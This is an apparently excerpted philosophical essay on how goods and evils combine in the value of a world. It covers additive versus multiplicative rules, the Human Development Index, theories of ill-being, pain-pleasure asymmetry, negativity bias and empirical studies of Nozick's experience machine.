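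Answers to such questions can reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as what they value. A cautious person may choose to be sure of one good thing because she dreads a completely wasted weekend, even if she thinks that enjoyment and friendship simply add up. Sums and products are also more alike than they appear. As long as every score is positive, multiplying the scores ranks outcomes in the same order as adding their logarithms. The two rules differ only once people have settled how to score the components, or when they compare gambles.

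These functions also don't by themselves determine the zero point. Their 0 is the worst outcome under consideration, which might be a dull weekend or a lifetime of torture. The same strongly complementary function can therefore describe lost value on one scale and something close to premise 3 on another. If 0 means torture, a product implies that an outcome with one component at its lowest level is as bad as torture.

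#### Products and unlimited evils

Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, considered additive, multiplicative and what they called quasi-additive forms. They proved that if utility has no limit in either direction, then either the rule is additive or preferences over some component reverse, so that more of it is sometimes better and sometimes worse. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants both a conjunctive rule and unlimited goods and evils.

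Ruth's formula for complements, u = 0.1e + 0.1f + 0.8ef, shows how a reversal happens. An extra unit of friendship is worth 0.1 + 0.8e, which becomes negative if we extend the scale below zero and her enjoyment falls below −0.125. Below that point, a better friendship makes her weekend worse, and it does more harm the worse her pain is. This is absurd for friendship but would make sense for some other components. A longer life, for example, is good for a happy person but bad for someone in endless agony. Moore would also have accepted some reversals, since he thought that delight improves the appreciation of beauty but makes cruelty worse.

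A defender of the conjunctive view can avoid the conclusion that values add by setting an upper limit on how good a world can be, or by denying that attitudes to gambles over one component are independent of the other components. The mixed rule denies this independence, because friendship adds value to a world that has every other good but none to a world that lacks one of them. If neither option is acceptable, and no component ever switches between making a world better and making it worse, then the value of a world must be the sum of the values of its components, and premise 2 fails.

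#### What people have told analysts

Keeney's survey describes several attempts to find the rule behind real people's judgements. Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots about the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and fuel remaining at touchdown. They fitted a more flexible relative of the multiplicative function, with eight constants for the three components, compared its implications with each pilot's choices between forty pairs of situations, and judged the match satisfactory. Keeney worked with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance the risk of running short against the waste of blood that passed its legal lifetime. He checked with her that the independence conditions held, and obtained a function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* sketches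 a six-component application to the development of Mexico City's airport.

These cases show that analysts can find a combination rule by questioning people, and that the rule need not be a sum. They do not show how people combine friendship, freedom and happiness. Fuel and visibility are means to a safe landing, and they interact because of how aircraft work. That interaction is causal, like the one between chronic pain and wealth. The people in these studies were also choosing within a familiar range. Even if a pluralist's values were complements over the range of an ordinary life, the same constants might not apply to worlds unlike any that people have experienced.

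### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, a widely used measure of well-being, has moved from a sum towards a product. The United Nations Development Programme publishes the index to compare countries, and it combines scores for health, education and income, each from 0 to 1. Until 2010, the Programme took the arithmetic mean of the three scores, which is their sum divided by three. It then switched to the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product.

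The change to a geometric mean penalises uneven development. A country that scores 0.6 on everything and one that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 both have an arithmetic mean of 0.6. The even country's geometric mean is also 0.6, but the uneven country's is about 0.42. The change also gives more weight to improving the lowest score. Under the arithmetic mean, the uneven country gains as much by raising its 0.9 to 1 as by raising its 0.1 to 0.2. Under the geometric mean, the second improvement raises its overall score about seven times as much as the first.

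This is a mild form of conjunctive value, because high income can still make up for part of a shortfall in health. But a score of 0 on one component makes the whole index 0, and when one score is near 0, gains in the others raise the geometric mean only slightly, which is troubling. For example, a country that scores 0.5 for education might raise its health score from 0.4 to 0.6, giving its people many extra years of life. If its income score is 0.9, the index rises by about 0.08. If its income score is 0.01, the index rises by less than 0.02, although the extra years may matter just as much to those who live them.

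The choice of a formula for comparing countries illustrates a drawback of using a product, even in its milder forms. The more one failing lowers the total, the less the total rises when people are helped in other ways while that failing lasts. The choice is not evidence about how the components of value really combine.

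## Whether great evils are simple

Whatever the combination rule, premise 3 requires at least one thing that is a great evil by itself. Pain is the obvious candidate, as it was for Moore. But if pain were bad only in combination with something else, a terrible world would also have to meet several conditions, and it might be no easier to reach than a wonderful one.

Philosophers call the bad side of a person's life ill-being, which is different from a shortage of well-being. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, defines a bad as a feature that makes a life worse than it would be with a neutral feature in its place. If Ruth has a cold and can't taste her supper, she misses a pleasure, but the tasteless supper is neutral. A kidney stone is a bad because her life would be better without it.

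### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

Hybrid theories of well-being hold that a life goes well only when someone enjoys things that are worth enjoying. They avoid hedonism's implication that someone who spends her life happily watching terrible television may be doing as well as anyone. They also avoid the implication of some forms of pluralism that a person with friends, knowledge and achievements is doing well even if she enjoys none of them.

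Derek Parfit described a theory like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He suggested that hedonists and their opponents might each have seen half of the truth, since pleasure in worthless things may have no value, and knowledge or love without any pleasure may have none either. The PhilPapers guide to the main works credits Robert Adams with a fuller version, on which well-being consists in enjoying the excellent. Shelly Kagan later worked through the details, such as whether the good thing has to be part of one's own life. For example, the beauty of a redwood grove might make someone who admires it better off, even though the trees aren't hers.

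Woodard's survey, *Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, also covers views on which neither ingredient is necessary but each increases the value of the other. In *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (doctoral dissertation, University of Toronto, 2018), Mathison calls the strict theories restrictive and the looser ones permissive.

On a restrictive theory, each good in a life is conjunctive. Ruth gains nothing from a view of hills if it doesn't move her, if it is really a painted screen, or if the hills she admires are in fact ugly. Like Moore's account of great goods, the theory does not imply that a very good life must contain every good.

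### The matching theory of ill-being

Kagan (2014), in *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, argues that the theory of what is bad for people often doesn't follow from the theory of what is good for them. If knowledge is good for people, for example, it is unclear whether the corresponding bad is ignorance, false belief or something else. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks the same question about the theory that people are well off when they get what they want. The corresponding bad could be failing to get something they want, or getting something they are averse to.

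On the simplest mirror image of a hybrid theory, a life goes badly only when someone suffers over something truly bad. This has an implication that hardly anyone would accept. Suppose a message reaches the cottage saying that Ruth's brother has died. She weeps all night, then learns in the morning that the message was meant for another family. Her brother was fine, so on this theory the night wasn't bad for her. If the theory were right, premise 3 would be in serious doubt, because a world of minds in groundless terror would be no worse than an empty one.

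Mathison considers a different mirror image. In a hybrid theory the attitude has to suit its object, so the opposite of enjoying something good is enjoying something bad. The restrictive version says that nothing else is bad for anyone, which has equally strange results. A woman's grief for her dead dog is not bad for her, because it suits the loss. If a man is delighted because he mistakes his sleeping lover for dead, his delight is not bad for him either, though it would be if she really were dead. Mathison concludes that no restrictive theory of ill-being is plausible. He reports that Kagan tries to avoid such results by holding that pain is always bad for the person who feels it, whatever its object. Mathison replies that this gives up the restrictive theory, since pain would then be bad on its own.

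A permissive theorist could say that each of two bads counts by itself but that together they are worse than their sum. Mathison imagines a woman who denies climate change in the face of the evidence and takes pleasure in her false belief, and he scores the denial and the pleasure at −10 each. On a permissive theory the total is worse than −20, but he has no clear sense that it is that bad. By contrast, he finds it plausible that an achievement worth 1 and enjoyment worth 1 could be worth 20 together. He therefore thinks that people who accept a hybrid theory of the good should simply add up the bads.

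This gives defenders of the conjunctive view a reason to treat goods and bads differently that does not depend on pain being especially terrible. It also resembles the mixed rule, under which goods multiply and evils add. They may be less pleased that it can make combined goods much larger than combined bads. In Mathison's example, two goods worth 1 each combine to make 20, while two bads worth −1 each make only −2. The good combination may be harder to achieve, but it is ten times as far from zero. Mathison notes that there may be more well-being available than ill-being on such a view, and suggests that its defenders could restore the balance by giving single bads more weight than single goods. They would then need a separate argument for the extra weight.

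### How many components can fall below zero

Premise 3 is strongest if every component can ruin a world, but Mathison's work on other goods suggests that some can't. He argues that autonomy, the capacity to run one's own life, has no negative counterpart, so a person with no autonomy lacks a good but doesn't suffer an additional bad. Knowledge has several possible opposites, and he thinks only some, such as believing something against the evidence, are bad in themselves.

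The odds of disaster depend on how many components can fall below zero. In the earlier example of ten independent components, each with a 0.05 chance of going very badly, the chance of complete success was 11% and the chance of at least one disaster was 40%. If only three components can fall below zero, and the rest end near zero at worst, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If only two can, it is just under 10%, slightly less than the chance of complete success. Under a conjunctive rule, a long list of values makes a very good world harder to reach, but it makes a very bad one easier to reach only if many of those values have real opposites.

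Mathison's claim about autonomy is open to dispute, since many people think that living under someone else's control is bad in itself, not just the absence of a good. But they need an argument for this beyond the fact that freedom is valuable.

### Pain and equally intense pleasure

If agony alone can make a world terrible, premise 3 is true even if bliss is as good as equally intense agony is bad. Mathison argues that pain carries more weight than pleasure. If so, the worst worlds are worse than they would otherwise be, and it takes less pain to produce a given amount of badness.

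The claim makes sense only if we can tell that a pain and a pleasure are equally intense without first judging that they are equally important. Knutsson doubted that anyone has a suitable unit. Mathison draws on Thomas Hurka's *Asymmetries in Value* (2010), which compares the weight of various goods with that of their opposing evils. Hurka points out that people can compare the intensity of the pain of torture with that of the pleasure of eating a jelly bean. He also proposes a rough way to measure intensity, by how much of a person's attention a feeling takes up. For example, Ruth can talk through a mild headache but not through the worst of the kidney stone.

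In a well-known thought experiment, the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld imagines a drug without drawbacks that gives people joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents. He thinks supplying this drug would clearly matter less than supplying anaesthesia. Mathison agrees, but he sees another possible explanation for this judgment. He thinks people can feel much more intense pain than pleasure, so those imagining the two drugs may be comparing a very strong pain with a weaker pleasure.

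Mathison therefore prefers to test pain and pleasure separately. Mayerfeld judged that twelve hours of severe torture would be worse than a lifetime of low-level misery. If pleasure worked the same way, twelve hours of euphoria would be better than a lifetime of mild pleasure, but Mathison thinks it clearly isn't. He concludes that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, while the value of pleasure does not.

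This shows the shapes of two curves, but not which is higher at a given point. Suppose a pleasure of intensity *x* is good by *x* units, while a pain of intensity *x* is bad by *x*²/50 units. Doubling the pain makes it four times as bad, which meets Mathison's test. But at intensity 10 the pain counts for only 2 units and the pleasure for 10, and pain outweighs pleasure only above intensity 50. Mathison needs to assume that mild pains matter at least as much as mild pleasures to conclude that pain is worse at every intensity. His argument works better for extreme suffering, which is what matters for strongly negative worlds, but even there it relies on people's reactions to torture, which evolution may have skewed.

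Woodard is less confident that anyone can make these comparisons. He tried to match the pleasure of a warm bath with an equally intense discomfort from being cold, but could not say firmly whether half an hour of each would leave his life better or worse overall. He also suspected that the two seemed equally intense to him because he had already judged them equal in value. Some psychologists believe that people can match intensities across the senses, such as the loudness of a sound with the sweetness of a taste, and Woodard allows that their methods may help. He sees less hope of measuring quantities of achievement and failure.

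It also matters whether ill-being gets extra weight in judging how well off a person is or only in judging the world. Some philosophers accept that a unit of ill-being is exactly as bad for Ruth as a unit of well-being is good for her, but hold that it counts for more when we judge the world. Woodard presents an objection by Toby Ord to this view. Suppose Ruth is hungry but wants to see the end of a film. Staying gives her 3 units of well-being and 2 of ill-being, so she is better off staying. But if ill-being counts double in judging the world, the world's value changes by 3 − 4 = −1. The world gets worse even though Ruth is better off and no one else is affected. Woodard calls the objection powerful but not decisive. Mathison's view avoids it because he thinks pain is worse *for the person who feels it*, so the extra weight is already counted in deciding whether Ruth is better off.

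### Complex evils

Some of the worst evils are complex. Betrayal requires trust, so only someone close to Ruth can betray her, though a stranger can rob her. Subjugation requires one party that has aims and another with the power to dominate it and frustrate those aims. Injustice requires someone with a claim to be treated in a certain way and someone who violates that claim.

Even failure can have several requirements. Mathison argues that the worst kind is bungling, in which a capable person does far worse than anyone could reasonably expect. A professional chef who burns toast fails in this way and a child does not, because bungling requires skill, an easy task and a bad result.

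Evils like these fit premise 3 badly, since a world full of betrayal must have contained a good deal of trust. They can still lead to mixed worlds in many ways, and their complexity does not make them rare. Betrayal would take a long time to explain to someone who knew nothing about people, yet it can happen wherever people rely on each other. But if all great evils were complex, a terrible world would need much structure, as a good world does.

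Suffering may be more complex than it looks. The people whom Chi exempts from the complexity argument could point out that torture involves helplessness, humiliation and the knowledge that another person is doing this on purpose, while a runner may put up with severe pain cheerfully. *Pain's Evils* makes the related claim that pain in general is bad partly because it is both unpleasant and disliked. Perhaps one can occur without the other. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia, some of whom smile when pinched or pricked, say that they feel the pain but don't mind it.

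Requiring both unpleasantness and dislike does little to make suffering less likely, because the two occur together in almost every creature that feels pain. Having a friend and having a free weekend coincide less reliably. The unpleasantness and the dislike also don't depend on anything outside the sufferer's mind.

Whether great evils are simple would matter more if simple pain could only become moderately bad. Suppose an hour of the worst simple pain scores −10 and an hour of the worst complex torment scores −100. For anyone who adds up suffering, ten hours of the simple pain are as bad as one hour of the torment. But some people, many of whom are especially worried about s-risks, believe that no amount of lesser pain is as bad as one case of extreme torment. They have the most reason to care whether extreme torment is simple.

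### Many kinds of bad, or one bad that is enough

Mathison's own intuition is that it is easier for life to go badly than well. He cites the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where Tolstoy writes that happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Mathison draws from this that there are more ways to be badly off than well off, and that only one thing has to go wrong to make someone unhappy.

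These claims are independent. Ruth's soup could be burnt, salty, watery or cold, so there are many kinds of bad soup, but a slightly salty soup may still make a good supper. Poison is a single fault, and it is enough to ruin the soup. Premise 3 is like the claim about poison. It could be true if pain were the only evil, and false if there were a thousand evils that were all easy to outweigh.

Psychologists have found good evidence that bad things are more varied than good things. Koch, Alves, Krüger and Unkelbach (2016), in *A General Valence Asymmetry in Similarity*, asked people to arrange words on a screen so that similar ones were close together. People placed positive words closer together than they placed negative words. The same pattern appeared when participants arranged their own experiences, and in existing collections of about 14,000 words and 1,000 pictures.

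In *Why Good Is More Alike Than Bad* (2017), Alves, Koch and Unkelbach attributed this to good qualities lying between bad extremes. A room can be too cold or too hot, and a person can be too timid or too reckless. If every attribute has one good middle range and two bad extremes, two attributes give nine combinations, and only one is good on both. With *n* attributes, one combination in 3ⁿ is good on all of them, which for ten attributes is one in 59,049.

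This looks like a small version of the conjunctive argument, and it recalls Aristotle's remark about virtue. But most of the other 59,048 combinations are mixed, and only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, are bad on all ten attributes. Whether a combination with nine good attributes and one bad one is bad overall depends on the combination rule, which the model does not include. Many attributes also don't fit the pattern. It is hard to see how someone could be too healthy, for example, and an attribute with only one bad extreme has two ranges instead of three.

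As with arrangements of matter, counting combinations doesn't show how often each occurs. If ten independent attributes each fall in their good range 95% of the time, all ten do so at once about 60% of the time. Unkelbach, Koch and Alves similarly argued in *The Evaluative Information Ecology* (2019) that good things are less diverse than bad ones but more frequent.

The claim that one bad is enough is closer to what *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) calls negativity dominance, which means that people judge a mixture of good and bad things more negatively than the sum of their separate judgements would predict. For example, a cockroach that runs over a delicious meal makes it inedible, but no delicious food makes a heap of cockroaches appetising. Riskey and Birnbaum (1974) found something similar in judgements of character when they asked students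 to rate people described by lists of good and bad deeds. Adding good deeds improved the ratings but could not fully make up for a seriously bad one.

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed a much wider range of research in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* and concluded that bad events, feedback and relationships generally affect people more than good ones do, with hardly any exceptions. One of the studies they discussed, by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

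The accident made a bigger difference than the lottery, but winning money may not be as good as being paralysed is bad. Like chronic pain, paralysis also makes other parts of life worse, so the study does not isolate a single bad. The victims' average was still above the midpoint of the scale, so many of them apparently did not rate their lives as unhappy even after the accident.

Later researchers have questioned how general the effect is. Alves, Koch and Unkelbach suggest that some of the apparent strength of bad things comes from their variety, since unusual things stand out more. In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018), Jennifer Corns argued that the evidence does not support one general bias. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) measured the heart rate and skin conductance of more than 1,000 people in 17 countries as they watched news stories. On average, people reacted more strongly to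 negative news, but individuals differed greatly.

Even a universal bias would only show how people judge, and they might judge badly. In an experiment by Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), participants found juice much less appealing after an experimenter briefly dipped a dead, sterilised cockroach in it, although the juice was safe. People may likewise react to a world that contains one terrible thing as if it contaminated everything else, when the other goods are as good as before. Or they may be right that some evils spoil everything. The experiments cannot show which is true.

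Chi and MichaelStJules think that people agree more about what is bad than about what is good, which might seem to make their judgements about evils more trustworthy. The philosophers R. N. Smart and J. J. C. Smart made similar claims earlier, with the example that people who disagree about poetry still agree about toothache. Woodard points out that writers who say this when discussing such views cite no evidence for it, and that people are often less aware of their negative feelings than of their positive ones.

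A commenter on Chi's post cited a survey by the blog Slate Star Codex as some evidence that opinion is less uniform. By the commenter's count, about 10% of respondents would choose a gamble between heaven and hell, with less than an even chance of heaven, over certain oblivion. Another commenter noted that 6% said they would prefer certain hell to not existing. Some of these people may have answered carelessly or imagined a fairly mild hell. But if others meant what they said, they don't think even hell is worse than not existing.

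## Whether pleasure captures what people value

If agony alone can make a world terrible, perhaps bliss alone can make one wonderful. Hedonists think it can, and if they are right, premise 1 of the conjunctive argument is false, because pleasure is the only good. Defenders of the argument have to show that people are right to value something besides pleasure, and that extra pleasure cannot make up for a lack of that other good, since premise 2 requires a very good world to score high on everything.

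### Nozick's experience machine

The most famous argument against hedonism is Nozick's (1974) *The Experience Machine*, which describes a machine that gives people any experience they want. A woman floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain through electrodes, so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She doesn't know she is in the tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside for the sake of others. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in for life.

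The machine could give Ruth better internal states than any real weekend could, but there would be no friend, no hills and no decisions about how to spend the day. If only internal states matter, she should plug in, so if she is right to refuse, something external matters as well.

Nozick suggested three things that people might value besides experience. They want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He then imagined other machines to fill these gaps, such as one that turns users into whoever they want to be and one that produces any result in the world that they would have produced. He thought these would still leave something out, because people want to live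 their lives themselves.

In 1989 he made the same point without a machine. He argued that few parents would wish their child a very satisfying life in which critics secretly laugh at the child's paintings, a seemingly faithful spouse has affairs and seemingly loving children feel only hatred, even if the child never found out.

People's reluctance to plug into an experience machine does not prove that reality is valuable, since they could be mistaken. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument is most convincing as an inference to the best explanation, which holds that so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is valuable for its own sake. This inference fails if something else explains their reluctance better.

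Even if Nozick's experience machine argument succeeds, it shows less than premise 2 requires. Nozick asked whether a life in the machine would be the best life, or tie for best, but a life can fall short of that and still be very good. He also allowed that a machine might be less objectionable if everyone shared the illusion. People in a shared simulation could have real friends and make real choices, so a world could keep many external goods without much contact with the physical universe.

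### What people choose

Most people do refuse Nozick's offer. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put it to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story was supposed to rule out, such as a worry that the machine would not work properly. Excluding those students, about 44 of the remaining 57 (77%) still chose reality.

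A more serious worry is status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things are. Everyone who reads Nozick's story believes they already live in reality, so refusing the machine also means keeping the life they know. Adam Kolber proposed reversing the choice in 1994, and Felipe De Brigard tested the idea in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). As The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man comes to the door, explains that, because of a mix-up, the reader's whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug them.

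De Brigard gave each version of the story to 24 undergraduates. Of those given no details of the life outside, 54% wanted to leave the machine. Of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, 13% wanted to leave, and of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did. Of those told only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay.

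The Monaco result is hard to explain if people care mainly about reality or mainly about pleasure. Leaving would probably have given the students more of both, but half chose to stay. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they have, whether or not it is virtual. However, the gap between 54% and 50% is a single student in a group of 24. Basil Smith also objected in 2011 that leaving the machine means losing everyone you know, so some students may have stayed for the people in their lives and not out of inertia.

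Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that reversing the choice makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing the bias. The 54% who would leave would therefore be giving up the only life they had known for one they knew nothing about. If the bias is equally strong in both directions, and the two groups of students were otherwise alike, the share who would prefer reality without the bias should be about halfway between 84% and 54%, or 69%. This estimate is rough because Nozick's machine also promises extra pleasure, while De Brigard's neutral version promises nothing.

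Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. In his story, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and will not remember choosing. Students had to say what was best for Boris, ignoring the effects on his family and society. Of 77 students, 54.5% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original scenario.

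Only part of that difference comes from Boris's divided past. In an earlier round of the experiment, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for a Boris who had already spent half his life in one, and 48% of 93 students chose it for a Boris who had only been offered a place. So balancing the status quo changed the result by about 12 points. Most of the rest came from clearing up worries about the machine and from asking about a stranger instead of oneself. Weijers thinks people judge more rationally for strangers, but they may also care less about what makes a stranger's life worthwhile. Philosophers are not much better than anyone else at avoiding such biases, and Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* found evidence against the idea that their training protects them.

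Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them the pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that replacing the machine with a pill changes the question, because someone on the pill still perceives the world as it is. Ruth would still be in the real hills with her real friend, but much happier than the circumstances warranted. The comparison suggests that many people dislike the machine because it cuts them off from the world, and that they mind artificial pleasure less.

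Other people seem to be a large part of what someone would miss in an experience machine. In Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, 42% of 140 Americans thought that they should, for their own sake, accept a vastly more enjoyable life in a machine, without contact with real people. A separate group of 101 were told that all their family and friends were already in machines of their own, and 68% of them would accept. But nearly a third preferred a less enjoyable life in reality, even without the people they loved.

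In all these experiments, life in the machine and real life differ, or may differ, in pleasure. Rowland therefore rewrote Boris's story so that both lives would be equally happy and long. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasurable.

Hedonists should regard Rowland's two lives as equally good, but he did not offer that as an answer. He replies that only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that choosing the real life means giving up no pleasure, so even someone who is 99% sure of hedonism has a reason to choose it, since it might be better and cannot be worse.

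| Experiment | More pleasure in | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Rowland, equally happy lives | Neither | 90% |
| Weijers, Nozick's original | Machine | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven, machine | Machine | 71% |
| Weijers, friends still outside | Machine | 58% |
| De Brigard, no details | Not stated | 54% |
| De Brigard, Monaco | Reality, probably | 50% |
| Weijers, Boris | Machine | 45% |
| Weijers, friends in machines | Machine | 32% |
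| De Brigard, prison | Machine | 13% |

Rowland thinks that many people believe reality is good in itself but pleasure matters more. This would explain why so few would leave the machine for a prison cell, and why nearly everyone chooses reality when they would lose no pleasure by doing so. If he is right, the experiments count against both hedonism and premise 2. Someone who thinks that reality has some value, but that Boris should still take the more enjoyable life, is letting pleasure make up for the loss of an external good. Only those who would choose reality however much pleasure they were offered instead hold the strict conjunctive view, and these experiments did not vary the amount of pleasure.

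Most of the experiments also concern what is good for one person, while the conjunctive argument concerns whole worlds. Inglis (2021) came closer by asking students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like bliss without the illusion of a world. Only 5.3% said it was a good future that we should desire to achieve. This is the clearest evidence that people do not think bliss is enough, though some students may have imagined that the bliss would be boring or disgusting. Those who rejected this future as a goal could also still think it better than an empty universe.

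### How many things people value

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), the economists Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues compiled 136 aspects of well-being from works of philosophy, psychology and economics. They asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that offered different combinations of these aspects, and used the choices to estimate each aspect's marginal utility, which is how much a small increase in it is worth to people. Happiness and life satisfaction had high marginal utilities, but so did aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedoms.

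In a later and much larger study, *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over a million choices about 126 aspects from 3,358 people, or around 300 per person. They also asked people how they were currently doing on those aspects.

These numbers do not mean that people have 126 or 136 basic values. Some aspects on the earlier list include many of the others, and many are useful for getting something else. Ruth might choose better health over more happiness because she expects to need her health to be happy later. Security is even more obviously a means. To find out whether she values freedom for its own sake, we would have to ask her to compare two lives that differ in freedom but are equally happy from beginning to end, as Rowland did with reality. As their article for the World Economic Forum (2015) explains, the economists also assume that a person's informed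 choices are the best guide to her welfare. A hedonist would reject this, because people can choose things that make their lives less pleasant.

Marginal utilities also reveal little about the combination rule. Suppose that Ruth's enjoyment (e) and friendship (f) both stand at 0.5, halfway between the worst and best levels. Her values might be complements, with u = 0.1e + 0.1f + 0.8ef, or substitutes, with u = 0.9e + 0.9f − 0.8ef, or they might simply add up, with u = 0.5e + 0.5f. A small increase in enjoyment is worth half its size under all three rules:

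Complements: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5

Substitutes: 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5

Sum: 0.5

When she has no friend at all, the same increase is worth 0.1, 0.9 or 0.5 of its size, depending on the rule. A survey of people with ordinary lives could therefore show that they care equally about enjoyment and friendship without showing whether a world without friendship could be very good. Data on how people are currently doing might help if friendless people put less weight on enjoyment than others do, but they may differ from others in other ways too.

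### Whether other goods are stand-ins for pleasure

Yudkowsky defended pluralism in the essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). A futurist had told him that pills would one day reproduce the joy of scientific discovery, and that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were possible and said he would make sure never to take them.

He accepted that people usually get some happiness from the things they pursue. But all value comes down to happiness only if happiness is the *only* thing that counts in their decisions, and that is much harder to show than that happiness is always involved. When he takes a painkiller while writing, he wants the headache to stop and he also wants to finish the essay. He did not claim that discoveries or works of art have value when nobody experiences them, and a beautiful pattern on a screen in a locked room is worth nothing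 to him. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it, so this good is conjunctive, like Moore's great goods.

A hedonist can reply that the other goods are proxies for pleasure. Friendship, knowledge and freedom have brought pleasure so reliably that people have come to want them without thinking about the pleasure. Wanting them this way also tends to bring more of it. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century hedonist, observed that people who aim too directly at pleasure tend to miss it. Someone who valued her friends only for the enjoyment they gave her would probably enjoy them less. So even if pleasure were the only good, we should expect people to feel that friendship matters in itself, which makes that feeling weak evidence against hedonism.

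Matthew Silverstein went further in 2000 and argued that the wish to stay out of the experience machine itself comes from the desire for pleasure, which shapes all our other desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this relies on a hidden motive, since most people who refuse the machine appear to be knowingly choosing less pleasure. It considers a weaker version more plausible, in which some people refuse because the thought of plugging in distresses them, just as fear of the drill keeps them from the dentist.

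Other hedonists suspect that people confuse what is good for them with what is morally admirable. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that a real life seems better than an identical life in the machine because only the real one contributes to the world. Students who refused the machine did mention their responsibilities to others. But when Weijers and Rowland told participants to set aside other people's interests, between 32% and 90% still chose reality. The share depended on how much pleasure was at stake and whether family and friends were already in machines. Some participants may have ignored the instruction, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of Rowland's 73 did.

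The proxy explanation shows how people could come to value friendship if hedonism were true, but it doesn't show that hedonism is true. A pluralist can similarly say that pleasure evolved to draw animals towards things that were already worth having. Hedonists who use such explanations also need a reason to trust the feeling that pleasure is good, since that feeling has a natural history too. They usually reply that anyone who feels intense pleasure can tell directly that it is good. This is a serious reply, but it supports the claim that pleasure is good much better than the claim that nothing else is.

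### Lives with every good except pleasure

*Lopsided Lives* (Pummer, 2017) challenges pluralism by reversing Nozick's case. A person in Nozick's experience machine has plenty of pleasure and almost nothing else, while Pummer considers people who have plenty of knowledge, friendship and freedom, but no pleasure and a great deal of pain.

A pluralist who adds up the goods has to accept that enough friendship and knowledge could make a life with pain and no pleasure arbitrarily good. If the pain subtracts 1,000 units of value and each year of friendship adds one, a life with 1,000,000 years of friendship scores +999,000. Pummer finds this hard to accept and proposes that a life with no pleasure and at least a certain amount of pain, P, cannot be better than some limit, however much else it contains.

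Suppose that two lives have no pleasure and are identical, except that one has an amount P of pain and the other has very slightly less. If the constraint applies only to lives with at least P pain, adding friendship to both lives can raise the second life's value without limit, while the first life's value stays below its ceiling. A tiny difference in pain then makes an enormous difference in value. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity and thinks it implausible.

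Replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual decline does not help. Suppose a life's value is the amount of its other goods multiplied by 1 − (pain/100). At a pain level of 99.9, the multiplier is 0.001, so a million units of friendship and knowledge are worth 1,000, and a billion are worth a million. At a pain level of 100, any amount is worth nothing. So the kind of product that the conjunctive view favours is also hypersensitive if the other goods have no upper limit.

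The pluralist could say that they do have one. Pummer replies that a longer life could always contain more friendship and knowledge. Another possibility is that the amounts have no limit but their contribution to a good life does. He illustrates this with painless lives that all contain 100 units of pleasure:

| Life | Units of other goods | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 5 | 300 |
| P | 200 | 999 |
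| W | 500 | 999.99 |
| V | 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

Going from 5 units to 200 adds 699 to the value of a life, while going from 500 to 20 million adds less than 0.01. Pummer finds it odd that the vastly larger increase adds almost nothing by comparison.

Many pluralists will not find this limit odd, since Ruth wants only a few close friends. But if they accept it, happiness will make up nearly all of the total value, as in the earlier example of a universe with a million stars, unless happiness also has a limit or depends on the other goods for its value. A pluralist who answers Pummer this way therefore moves closer to the symmetric view.

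Severe pain takes over a human's attention, so a person in constant agony could not have much friendship or knowledge. Pummer therefore asks us to imagine a being who lives a delightful and accomplished life, and then to swap its pleasures for equally strong pains while everything else stays the same. If Ruth were such a being, she would still walk the hills, joke with her friend and learn the names of the birds, but every moment would feel like the kidney stone. Pummer concedes that this will not persuade people who doubt that such a being is possible.

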